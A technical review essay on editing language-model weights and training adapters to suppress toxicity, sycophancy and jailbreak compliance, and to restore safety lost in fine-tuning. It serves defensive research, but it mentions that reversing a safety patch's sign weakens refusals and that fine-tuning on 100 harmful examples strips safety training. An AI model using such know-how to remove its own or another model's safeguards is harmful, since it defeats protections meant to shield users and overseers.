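In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had already edited a model's weights using a direction from its activations, although they did train a small linear classifier, or probe. The probe used the activations to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text with about 90% accuracy, and its weights supplied the direction.

They added a multiple of this direction to the 16,384 of 352,256 rows in LLaMA2-7B's gate projections that pointed most nearly opposite to the probe. Gate projections are the matrices that determine how strongly each unit in a layer fires. The units for the selected rows are normally inactive when the model produces toxic text, but after the edit they fire and push the output away from such text. Within each layer this is also a rank-one change, but the direction is in the row vector k, so it controls when the patch acts and not what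 it writes.

The edit lowered toxicity from 51.4 to 5.2 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 79.1 to 39.9 on ToxiGen, more than plain negation did on either test. MMLU stayed at 41.7, and the average of four control tasks fell from 35.9 to 34.9. The edit took half an hour on one GPU, compared with 6.9 hours for the task vector.

Adding the probe to randomly chosen rows also lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score, to 15.0, but left the ToxiGen score at 74.5. Careful selection therefore mattered more on ToxiGen, the harder test. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA2-70B, an unusually large model for this literature, the edit lowered RealToxicityPrompts toxicity from 43.5 to 11.8, but ToxiGen toxicity only from 84.2 to 67.7.

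### Training-free task vectors, term by term

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (September 2026) puts the direction back in the column, where it determines what the patch writes, and uses a new row. For each matrix W, the method builds the patch from a steering direction, an expected input and a decomposition of W.

To compute the **steering direction, s̄**, the researchers combined 20 questions with five system prompts that induce a trait, such as sycophancy, and five that suppress it. They sampled ten answers to each combination, for 1,000 per side. GPT-4.1 mini scored every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded answers that were incoherent or didn't show the intended behavior. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers on each side, subtracted the suppressed average from the induced one, and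 scaled the result to length 1.

**The expected input, μ.** This is the average vector that W receives on the same data.

**The singular value decomposition.** Any matrix is a sum of separate channels:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Channel i responds to inputs along vᵢ, multiplies them by the gain σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. The patch keeps all the input directions and gains, but makes every channel write along s̄:

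ΔW = α s̄qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ

The sign term is necessary because the decomposition doesn't fix which way each vᵢ points. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ gives the same W. Choosing the sign by comparison with μ makes every channel respond positively to the expected input, so that

q·μ = Σ σᵢ|μ·vᵢ|

This sum can't be negative, so a patch with a positive α pushes the expected input toward the trait. Rank-One Safety Injection lacks this guarantee. Before scaling by α, the patch is the same size as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. An α of 0.05 therefore makes a change 5% as large as W in any layer.

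In the two-by-two example, the channels respond to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with gains of 2 and 1. If the expected input is (1, −1), then q is (2, −1) and q·μ is 3, so the patch adds 3α times the steering direction. But the guarantee covers only the average input. For the input (0, 1), q·z is −1, so the patch pushes it opposite to the steering direction.

These patches can be added and subtracted because q doesn't depend on the steering direction. For a fixed W and μ, the patches for two traits share the same row:

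α₁s̄₁qᵀ + α₂s̄₂qᵀ = (α₁s̄₁ + α₂s̄₂)qᵀ

Adding two patches is then the same as adding their steering directions, and a negative α reverses the steering. The researchers estimated μ separately for each trait, so some signs in q can differ between traits and the equation holds only approximately. The equation also describes only the weights. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the change, so experiments are needed to determine whether the behaviors also add.

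### Suppressing traits in Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers first tuned each patch to strengthen its trait, then reversed its sign. The sycophancy patch changed one attention matrix in each of six middle layers, with α = 0.05. The change to each matrix can be stored as two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch contains fewer than 50,000 numbers.

Llama 3.1 8B is hardly sycophantic by default, scoring 3.6 out of 100 with the same GPT-4.1 mini judge. To create sycophancy to suppress, the researchers paired each of 20 test questions with each of five system prompts that encouraged it, and sampled ten answers per pair. With these prompts, the score rose to 92.1. The researchers did the same for evil and hallucination.

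| Llama 3.1 8B | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU (sycophancy edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, no inducing prompt | 0.0 | 17.0 | 3.6 | 68.3 |
| Unpatched, with inducing prompt | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 |
| Activation steering | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 68.1 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 62.2 |
| Ordinary task vector | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| Training-free task vector | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 68.4 |

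The training-free patch lowered sycophancy to 14.6, less than half the score with an ordinary task vector, and left MMLU essentially unchanged. Sun and colleagues' Steer2Edit suppressed sycophancy further but lowered the MMLU score by six points. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the ordinary task vector, because the researchers chose every method's strength for amplifying the trait, whereas Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of their task vectors for suppression.

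A bigger question is whether the patch suppressed sycophancy or made the model pay less attention to system prompts in general. GPT-4o flattered users without being instructed to, but this experiment measured resistance to instructions to flatter, so either effect would produce a good score. The hallucination patch alone lowered evil from 95.4 to 26.2 and sycophancy from 92.1 to 50.6, which is consistent with reduced attention to system prompts but also with overlap among the three directions. Testing the patched model on harmless system prompts, such as an instruction to answer in French, would help distinguish these two explanations.

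The sycophancy patch had a much smaller effect on separate question sets about users' opinions. The score fell from 95.3 to 92.1 for questions about language technology, from 91.2 to 88.2 for philosophy, and from 83.5 to 75.3 for politics. I expect an operator's results on a naturally sycophantic model to fall between these modest changes and the large ones in the table, but this is a guess.

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) explicitly set out to make models resist a particular instruction. They gave models the same 25 questions with orders to answer falsely or truthfully, and looked for weights whose inputs were much more active under orders to lie. They then rescaled the 4% of weights in each matrix that scored highest on this difference, a change that generally isn't rank one. Across five models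 with 3 to 8 billion weights, the average rate of honest answers under orders to lie rose from 63.0% to 84.9%. An honesty prompt achieved 77.4%.

They also required that honesty fall by less than five points when the instruction was to be honest, which rules out an edit that makes the model do the opposite of what it is told. A separate edit to counter instructions to give sexist answers lowered the rate of such answers from 57.9% to 24.3%, and to 11.9% when combined with a fairness prompt. One of the edit strengths they tried sets the selected weights to zero, which an operator could reverse only with a saved copy of the original values.

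### Subtracting several traits at once

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* also tests the sum of all three suppression patches. On Llama 3.1 8B, evil fell to 0.03, hallucination to 1.5 and sycophancy to 1.9. The sycophancy patch alone had reduced sycophancy to 14.6. MMLU stayed at 68.4, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 77.1 to 79.2. Subtracting three ordinary task vectors instead lowered GSM8K to 32.9.

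On the sycophancy questions, however, coherence fell from 90.2 with the sycophancy patch alone to 61.1 with all three. Adding just the hallucination patch to the sycophancy patch lowered it to 62.3. Some of the extra reduction in sycophancy may therefore come from worse answers rather than franker ones, and the drop in coherence didn't show in either exam's scores. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the three patches brought every trait score below 1 and kept coherence above 83, but the GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 69.6.

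### Safety Direction Adapter: one patch for a family of models

The experiments above mostly patch the same model that supplied the activations. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) considers an organization that downloads someone else's fine-tuned model, which may have lost some of its safety training. The method extracts a direction once from the original safety-trained chat model and loads the resulting patch onto models fine-tuned from it.

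The patch uses the amplification formula, ΔW = λv(vᵀW), where v is again the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. In the main version, each layer has its own v, and the patch changes the layer's two matrices that write to the residual stream. Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the large ones. Reversing the sign of the patch weakens refusals, so they recommend controlling access to the direction files.

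ΔW is a column times a row, so it fits the LoRA format exactly, with B = √λ v and A = √λ vᵀW. Standard software can therefore attach and remove it. For the small models, computing the directions from about 6,000 prompts takes one to two minutes on a single GPU.

The stored row vᵀW comes from the original chat model. If fine-tuning has weakened a descendant's refusals, the descendant's own weights might contain little refusal behavior to amplify, as in the Dolphin experiments. The stored patch instead adds a fraction of what the original model's matrix would have produced.

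Han and Takahashi tested 14 checkpoints with 1 to 2 billion weights, nine from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family, including the chat model at the head of each family. They also tested five checkpoints each from the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B families. Their 15 benchmarks contain 12,538 prompts and produce four scores out of 100, where higher is better: safety, refusal to assist cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability. They used about 60% of the prompts to find directions and the rest for scoring.

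The Llama-1B experiments also included two rival methods. SafetyLock steers activations while the model runs, and RESTA adds a full-size safety vector to the weights. The table gives the average change in each score across the fine-tuned models.

| Models and method | Safety | Cyber | Accepts harmless | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
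| Llama 1B, RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Llama 1B, SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 1.7B, Safety Direction Adapter | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 1.7B, one direction for all layers | +12.2 | +26.8 | −21.8 | −12.8 | +1.1 |
| Llama 8B, Safety Direction Adapter | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 27B, Safety Direction Adapter | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

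In the Llama-1B group, safety had fallen by 4.9 points on average, and the patch raised it by 8.5, above the level of the original chat model. The 4.9 average includes the raw Llama-3.2-1B, which isn't really a descendant of the chat model because it comes from before chat training. It scored 17.5 points lower on safety, and without it the average loss would be about 3.1 points. The general scores mean little at this size, because even the chat model scored only 16.9.

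In the Qwen-1.7B models, by contrast, acceptance of harmless requests had dropped by 20 points, while safety hadn't fallen at all. The patch lowered acceptance slightly further. A harsher version, which uses one direction for all layers with λ = 1, improved the cyber score by 26.8 points, but the models then accepted only 4.6% of harmless requests. At 27 billion parameters, the main version lowered the four-score average because its losses on harmless requests and general ability outweighed its gains.

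RESTA matched the adapter's average improvement on Llama-1B, doing better on harmless requests but worse on safety. SafetyLock's gains came with a large rise in over-refusal. The adapter had an advantage over both because Han and Takahashi computed its directions from other prompts in the same benchmarks, while RESTA and SafetyLock used data that their developers had released.

The sizes of all these changes are uncertain because the scores depend on a majority vote among three language-model judges. All three agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and using only one judge's votes could turn the small models' safety gain into a loss.

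Three of the eight Llama-1B descendants, including Vikhr-Instruct, lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points overall, which the averages also obscure. Han and Takahashi suspected that the harmless prompts used to compute the direction were the cause. Many came from tests of over-refusal and general ability, so subtracting their average activations could push the patch away from the behavior those tests reward. When they used ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset instead, Vikhr-Instruct's change in accepting harmless requests went from −4.8 to +1.2 points, and its overall change from −1.8 to +0.5. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful data, the change on harmless requests went from −4.2 to +4.5, but the safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

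## Training a LoRA adapter as a safety fix

Developers can train a patch on examples of the behavior they want instead of computing it from a formula. This takes more compute, but it doesn't depend on finding a good direction in the activations. The most common version is a LoRA adapter trained to make the model refuse harmful requests. Mou and colleagues call this adapter a safety patch, and they tested it on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

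### From red-team finding to finished patch

The process starts with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find harmful requests it fails to refuse. Mou and colleagues took their attacks from SafeEdit, a public dataset. Its training set has about 4,000 harmful prompts disguised with 15 kinds of jailbreak, and each prompt is paired with a safe reply. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and SafeEdit's makers used a classifier to find unsafe ones and corrected them by hand.

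The next step is to freeze the model's weights, add the matrices A and B, and train only those two to minimize

−Σ log p(safe reply | harmful prompt)

The model computes p with the weights W + (α/r)BA. Mou and colleagues generally set the rank r to 8 and α to 16, so the factor α/r doubles the adapter's output. The training set contained no ordinary questions.

Tests of the patch on other attacks used three collections of harmful prompts. The hardest was WildJailbreak, whose synthetic jailbreaks imitate tactics from real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled the responses safe or unsafe. The control tasks were MMLU, 500 competition math problems, a programming test, and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o scores answers from 1 to 10 across 80 conversations.

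They also retrained all the weights, once on the same safety data alone and once with 12,000 ordinary instructions mixed in. Mixing in such instructions is the usual way to protect general ability.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | MMLU | Math | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpatched | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| LoRA, safety data | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
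| All weights, safety data | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| All weights, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 | 7.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unpatched | 40.1% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.8% | 69.5 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8 | 61.4 | 6.80 |
| Mistral-7B, unpatched | 56.7% | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
| LoRA, safety data | 7.2% | 53.4 | 12.6 | 6.20 |
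| All weights, safety data | 0% | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.08 |
| All weights, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5 | 14.4 | 5.83 |

The Llama adapter stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point. The Qwen adapter preserved the control scores just as well, but about one attack in thirteen still succeeded. Mistral-7B did worst on the control tasks, losing more than three points on MMLU and a third of a point on MT-Bench. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, attack success fell from 29.6% to 6.1%, while the math score fell from 74.8 to 71.0.

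In every model, the adapter blocked more WildJailbreak attacks than full training on mixed data did. The comparison doesn't include an adapter trained on mixed data, so it doesn't show whether adding some ordinary examples would have prevented the losses in Mistral.

The MMLU scores depend on format as well as knowledge, because an answer counted as correct only if it began with the right letter. Training on mixed data raised Llama's score by nearly nine points, probably because the 12,000 ordinary instructions taught it to follow the answer format rather than that much new knowledge. A one-point drop could also reflect formatting.

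Results were better on the other attack collections. The Qwen adapter let through 0.85% of attacks in SG-Bench, which applies six fixed jailbreak techniques to its harmful requests. One reason may be that these techniques resemble SafeEdit's more than WildJailbreak's do.

### Preference training and repeated rounds

SafeEdit also includes an unsafe reply to each prompt, so it can be used for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. Adapters trained with DPO gave less protection, and WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time on Llama, 29.4% on Qwen and 40.0% on Mistral. General ability held up slightly better overall, with Llama scoring 54.4 on MMLU.

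Mou and colleagues found that DPO changes the weights less than refusal training does, which fits both results. But in the full-parameter experiments, they trained for one pass through the data with DPO and three with refusals, so some of the gap in scores may come from the amount of training rather than the method. Full-parameter DPO can still damage general ability. It lowered Llama's MMLU score to 11.8 when the training data contained only safety examples.

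A deployed model would need further patches as testers find new attacks. To simulate this, the researchers divided the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and trained on one group after another.

| Refusal-trained LoRA | Llama attack success | Llama MMLU | Qwen attack success | Qwen MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 18.3% | 54.5 | 40.1% | 70.4 |
| After round 1 | 10.8% | 54.1 | 32.6% | 70.2 |
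| After round 2 | 5.8% | 53.5 | 21.7% | 70.0 |
| After round 3 | 1.5% | 53.7 | 14.6% | 69.8 |

Each round helped, and the MMLU losses stayed below one point. Llama's MT-Bench score fell slightly each round, from 7.43 to 7.16. Three rounds of full-parameter DPO, the only alternative in this experiment, left the attack success rate against Llama at 8.7% and lowered its MMLU score to 44.7.

Training in rounds was less effective than training on all 15 types at once, which had reduced attack success to 0.45% on Llama and 7.8% on Qwen. An operator who keeps the old examples might get better results by training a new adapter on the full set each time. The experiment also used a fixed list of attacks, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would adapt to each patch.

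### The missing over-refusal test

A model trained only on refusals could easily learn to refuse too much, yet Mou and colleagues didn't run an over-refusal benchmark on their adapters. The control scores rule out indiscriminate refusal, but they come from exam questions and math problems, which rarely sound dangerous. A patched model could answer all of these and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

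The researchers may already have had prompts for measuring over-refusal. WildJailbreak's test set has 2,210 prompts, including benign ones written to look like jailbreaks. Every attack success rate reported for it is a multiple of 0.05%, which is what 2,000 prompts would produce. If the other 210 were the benign ones, the researchers could have measured over-refusal by running those too.

The researchers compared the models' internal signals on benign and jailbreak instructions. Relative to full training, the adapter changed the signals less on benign instructions and more on jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but the benign instructions came from AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, so the result is little evidence of how the adapter affects harmless requests that sound harmful.

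### Are the adapter's directions special?

Mou and colleagues propose that the adapter's side effects are mild because it works in directions that the original model hardly uses. They found that the adapter changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain the mild side effects.

To test this, they used the singular value decomposition to find the eight strongest input directions of each matrix, V₀ for the original W and V_Δ for the change ΔW, and computed

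V_Δᵀ V₀

This gives an 8 by 8 table of overlaps between directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The researchers measured similarity by the largest entry and reported the five highest values across the model's matrices. These were typically below 0.1 for the adapter and generally above 0.4 for full training.

A value below 0.1 means the adapter's directions are nearly as unrelated to the model's main directions as random ones would be. In 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the largest of 64 such overlaps is about 0.04. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 200 of these matrices, and taking the highest value across all of them raises the chance level to about 0.06. The 0.4 for full training is more surprising because it is far above chance.

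The proposed explanation also relies on a mathematical argument that low overlap prevents interference. The argument would hold if V₀ contained every direction that W responds to, but V₀ contains only eight directions out of thousands. In the two-by-two layer from the introduction, the strongest input direction is (1, 0) and the patch responds only to (0, 1), so their overlap is zero. The patch still changed the output for (1, 2) from (2, 2) to (3, 2), because ordinary inputs can have a nonzero second coordinate. Interference depends on how strongly ordinary inputs activate the adapter, which the comparison of internal signals tests more directly.

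Two other adapters, one trained on 4,000 finance examples and the other on 4,000 programming examples, better support the researchers' account. Both overlapped more with the original directions than the safety adapter did, and both damaged general ability more. Adapters of the same rank have the same chance level of overlap, so high dimensionality can't explain this difference in overlap. Still, three adapters are too few to establish that overlap causes the damage. None of these measurements covers overlap between two patches.

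### Reasoning models and a rival explanation

Mou and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested refusal-trained adapters on three of them, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Other researchers had found that safety training makes such models worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax.

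Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved a checkpoint after every pass through the training data, so they could compare the methods at many levels of safety. The adapters became about as safe as the fully trained models while keeping most of their accuracy in math, science and programming. Accuracy dropped slightly in some cases, such as programming for the 14-billion-parameter model. The safety tests used plainly worded harmful questions, not jailbreaks, and the evaluation had no over-refusal test.

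In the 14-billion-parameter model, an adapter of rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between safety and reasoning. Training it in only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked almost as well as training it in all of them. Full training spread its changes over many directions, with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers.

One explanation for the adapters' advantage is their low rank, based on a simplified mathematical model with an old task and a new one. Each task is a linear map that depends on its own set of input directions, and the two sets are perpendicular by assumption. The new task's inputs contain slight noise along the old task's directions, which the correct output ignores. Full training eventually learns to ignore those directions completely, and this erases the old task. A low-rank update can't correct everything, so it uses its few dimensions where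 they reduce the error most, which is along the new task's directions.

An adapter with more rank than the new task needs will spend the excess on erasing the old one. If the noise is small and the adapter's rank r is at least r_new, the rank that the new task needs, the error on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r_new) / d_old

C is the error of a model that has lost the old task entirely. The intrinsic dimension d_old is the sum of the squared gains in the old task's channels, divided by the largest squared gain. It is high when the task relies on many channels of similar strength. A rank-8 adapter for a task that needs rank 1 has an excess rank of 7. For this adapter, the bound is 6% of C if d_old is 118.5, one of the values in the simulations, and 45% if d_old is 15.5.

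In this model, perpendicular directions alone don't protect the old task, which is still lost under full training. The model could also explain the overlap of 0.4 that Mou and colleagues measured, because an update that erases the original weights has to point along their main directions. I find this account more convincing than the one based on orthogonality, although a linear model is very different from a language model.

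Two results don't fit this explanation neatly. It predicts that excess rank harms general ability, but Mou and colleagues found slightly more harm at very low ranks, and their 14-billion-parameter model needed rank 16 for its best result. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA gave no good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension. But the models Mou and colleagues patched successfully were ordinary chat models too. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's small size could be the real cause, and testing larger models from the same family would help settle this.

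### Adapters with switchable policies

A refusal adapter can only be applied or removed as a whole, so an operator can't remove its rule about privacy and keep its rule about violence. Training an adapter for every combination of eight rules would take 256 adapters. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) instead trained a hypernetwork, which produces weights for another network. It takes written safety policies as input and produces the adapter's matrices A and B from those the operator hasn't switched off.

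The training data came from giving a reasoning model harmful prompts with and without the relevant policy and recording both responses. The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that recreate the right response for each setting, with no policy text in the prompt. With all policies on, the share of safe responses rose from 70.8% to 90.1% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 80.0% to 97.6% in one with 7 billion. Putting the policies in the prompt instead gave 87.5% and 93.6%, and in the larger model it used about 2,080 tokens per query, compared with 580 with the adapters.

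Switching a policy off only partly reversed its effect. After the first of two training stages, the smaller model still responded safely to 83.9% of harmful prompts when the policy for each prompt was off, compared with 70.8% for the original model. Pathmanathan and Huang note that the original model already refuses some categories, such as violence, but those refusals can't explain the increase. The remaining policies probably make the model more cautious in general. Removing the whole adapter would restore the original behavior, so the adapter is more fully reversible than any single policy within it.

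### A learned prefix as a smaller alternative

If rank 1 is sometimes enough, a fix might not need to change the weights at all. Arif and colleagues compared their learned prefix of fifty artificial tokens with LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B. They trained the prefix and the adapters on the same data, first to imitate a less toxic model and then with DPO. The toxicity score, which averages the worst of several responses to each prompt, started at about 0.78.

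| Patch | Trainable parameters | Toxicity reduction | Extra inference time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73% | 24% | 2.3 hours |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69% | 22.5% | 2.0 hours |
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 69% | 2.5% | 1.7 hours |

The rank-1 adapter that matched the prefix's result is only about 12 times the prefix's size. The prefix also loses its speed advantage if the operator merges the adapter into the weights, because the prefix always takes up fifty tokens of input. The prefix therefore best suits an operator who wants both a detachable patch and a fast model.

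The prefix can also lower MMLU scores. On Llama-2-7B, the score fell only from 45.7 to 45.1. On Aya-23-8B, the prefix reduced the share of prompts that drew a toxic response from 88.3% to 1.7%, but MMLU fell from 49.4 to 44.0.

Arif and colleagues trained another prefix to restore refusals in three models that had become too compliant. It lowered attack success from about 70% to zero in all three, matching the safer models that supplied the example refusals. The only control measure for this prefix was perplexity, and each patched model's perplexity equaled its safer counterpart's to four decimal places. Such exact agreement would be very unlikely unless both models gave essentially the same stock refusals. Those refusals are appropriate for the harmful test prompts, but the experiment doesn't show how the patched models respond to harmless ones.

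### Hotfixes for faulty code

Narrower faults are easier to check. *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code* (Yang and Lo, 2024) borrows the term "hotfix", which means a small, temporary change that quickly corrects one problem. The paper tries to fix code models that reproduce known bugs because they learned from code written before the bugs were fixed. In one example, a model wrote code that searched an entire error report for a colon when it should have searched only the first line.

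They trained LoRA adapters on pairs of buggy and corrected code. Simply training a model to avoid the buggy version destroyed its ability to write meaningful code, much as gradient ascent did in the toxicity experiments. They therefore combined two terms:

½ [L_fixed + L_fixed / (L_fixed + L_buggy)]

L_fixed and L_buggy measure how poorly the model predicts the corrected and the buggy code. The second term rewards a larger L_buggy, but the term can't fall below zero, so making the buggy code even more unlikely has a diminishing effect on the loss.

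The test used about 1,690 unseen prompts, with ten completions each. In CodeGen-350M, a model with 350 million weights, exact copies of the known bugs fell from 2,943 to 1,639, and exact copies of the corrections rose from 1,829 to 3,811. A version with 2 billion weights improved by similar proportions. Adding a comment that described the correct code to the prompt reduced the bugs by only 8% and 11% in the two models. Most completions matched neither the bugs nor the corrections, and Yang and Lo didn't check whether those completions worked.

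A second hotfix taught the models to write a placeholder instead of an email address. Training on 640 examples took five minutes for the smaller model, and the number of addresses in 20,000 outputs fell from about 1,700 to 12. This is a favorable case because email addresses are easy to recognize and the correct replacement is always the same.

The bug hotfix had side effects even in these small models. The share of programming problems that the larger model could solve within 100 attempts fell from 32.9% to 30.4%. Adding a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unaffected code raised it to 31.1% and barely weakened the fix. Yang and Lo conclude that the remaining loss isn't statistically significant, but with only 164 problems, the test could easily miss a small loss. Perplexity on general code still rose by about 30%.

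Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, used a stricter control task. They edited three code models to stop recommending outdated functions, such as torch.svd() in the PyTorch library, and required completions for unrelated functions to stay exactly the same. Of ten editing methods, AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, was best at teaching the new functions, but it also changed many unrelated completions.

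To fix this, they measured how sensitive each layer was to each function, froze the layers that mattered for all functions, and edited only those that mattered specifically for the target. This improved the score for leaving other completions unchanged by 45% to 79%, depending on the model, with similar success on the target. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results from training safety adapters in the middle layers suggest that choosing layers may help safety adapters too, although neither team tested whether it reduces over-refusal.

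A fix that removes some faults can introduce others. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, fine-tuned several models to write more secure code, using LoRA for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model with 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning removed more security weaknesses than any of three prompting strategies, and it eliminated SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers insert commands into a database query. But some of the repaired programs had new weaknesses, often because the code added to check users' input was faulty.

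## Restoring safety lost in fine-tuning

Many customers fine-tune an aligned model, one its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests, for their own tasks. This can weaken the refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on conversations between patients and doctors raised its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 1.2% to 38.9%. Fine-tuning it to use software tools instead raised the rate only to 3.5%.

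The loss also varies between models. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, and the attack success rate rose from 3% to 87%. With Llama-3-8B, it rose by only about three percentage points. The 87% is somewhat misleading because it counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and GPT-4 rated the answers' average harmfulness at only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Deliberate misuse does more damage, with Llama-2-7B's average reaching 4.66 after training on just 100 harmful examples.

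Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service therefore need a repair that keeps what the customer paid for. The customer's model is

θ_ft = θ_aligned + Δ_user

where Δ_user is the task vector from the customer's training. A repair has to undo the part of Δ_user that weakens refusals and leave the rest.

### Moving partway back

Farn and colleagues used the simplest repair, which is to average the models before and after fine-tuning:

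θ_repaired = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_ft = θ_aligned + λΔ_user

This needs only the two checkpoints and some task data for choosing λ. The best values were around 0.5 to 0.6, so the repair discards almost half of the customer's change. For Llama-3-8B, the task scores didn't suffer:

| Task | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, repaired | Task score: aligned, fine-tuned, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
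| Medical advice | 38.9% | 4.1% | 0.52, 0.57, 0.57 |
| Reasoning | 14.8% | 6.4% | 0.61, 0.68, 0.69 |
| Writing code | 11.7% | 4.3% | 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Using tools | 3.5% | 2.4% | 0.93, 0.96, 0.96 |

Fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights further than these tasks required. But the medical score is a weak control. It measures how closely the answers resemble the doctors' answers, and it rose by only 0.05 in the first place, so it could easily miss a loss of medical detail.

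All the training data was harmless, and the models had 2 or 8 billion weights. If a customer's data contains harmful examples, half of Δ_user may still be enough to make the model comply. Interpolation cannot separate the two parts of Δ_user.

### Adding a safety vector

RESTA, the method of Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, keeps all of Δ_user and adds a safety vector δ:

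θ_repaired = θ_ft + λδ, where δ = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned

Bhardwaj and colleagues created the unaligned model by training the aligned model to answer 100 harmful questions. If they had used the raw model from before chat training, δ would contain conversational skill as well as safety. Their δ is therefore the task vector for harmful compliance with its sign reversed, and RESTA applies negation to a different fine-tuned version of the same model. Unlike interpolation, it gives one stored patch that works for many customers.

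The experiments used Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on five harmless datasets, covering instructions in three languages, code and math, with λ = 0.5 throughout. Across three sets of harmful questions, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA result also relies on DARE, which randomly drops some of the weight changes from fine-tuning before the merge. Task scores fell by about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

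The 100 questions came from CatQA, a benchmark that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote and also used for testing. With LoRA, the share of unsafe answers on CatQA fell from 33.6% to 12.2%, a smaller proportional drop than on the other sets, even though the overlap could have improved the CatQA results. The bigger weakness was in Chinese, where the rate on a translated CatQA fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, compared with 15.3% for the original aligned model.

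### Projecting the customer's update

Safe LoRA edits the customer's adapter instead of adding anything to it. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the raw model's weights from the chat model's:

V = W_chat − W_raw

They treat the output directions in V as the safe ones and multiply the customer's update BA by a matrix built from them:

BA → C(BA), where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The method makes this replacement only in layers where BA and C(BA) differ enough in direction. It requires two checkpoints, which many developers of open-weight models publish, but no data.

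The geometric argument is less convincing than it looks. An update that exactly reverses alignment is −V, which lies entirely within the directions of V, so projecting it onto those directions would leave it unchanged. When V is square and has full rank, the exact projection matrix, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, is the identity and leaves every update unchanged. C is a faster approximation, but it isn't a projection, because doubling V doubles C. Some of its effect may come from shrinking the customer's update rather than from choosing the right directions.

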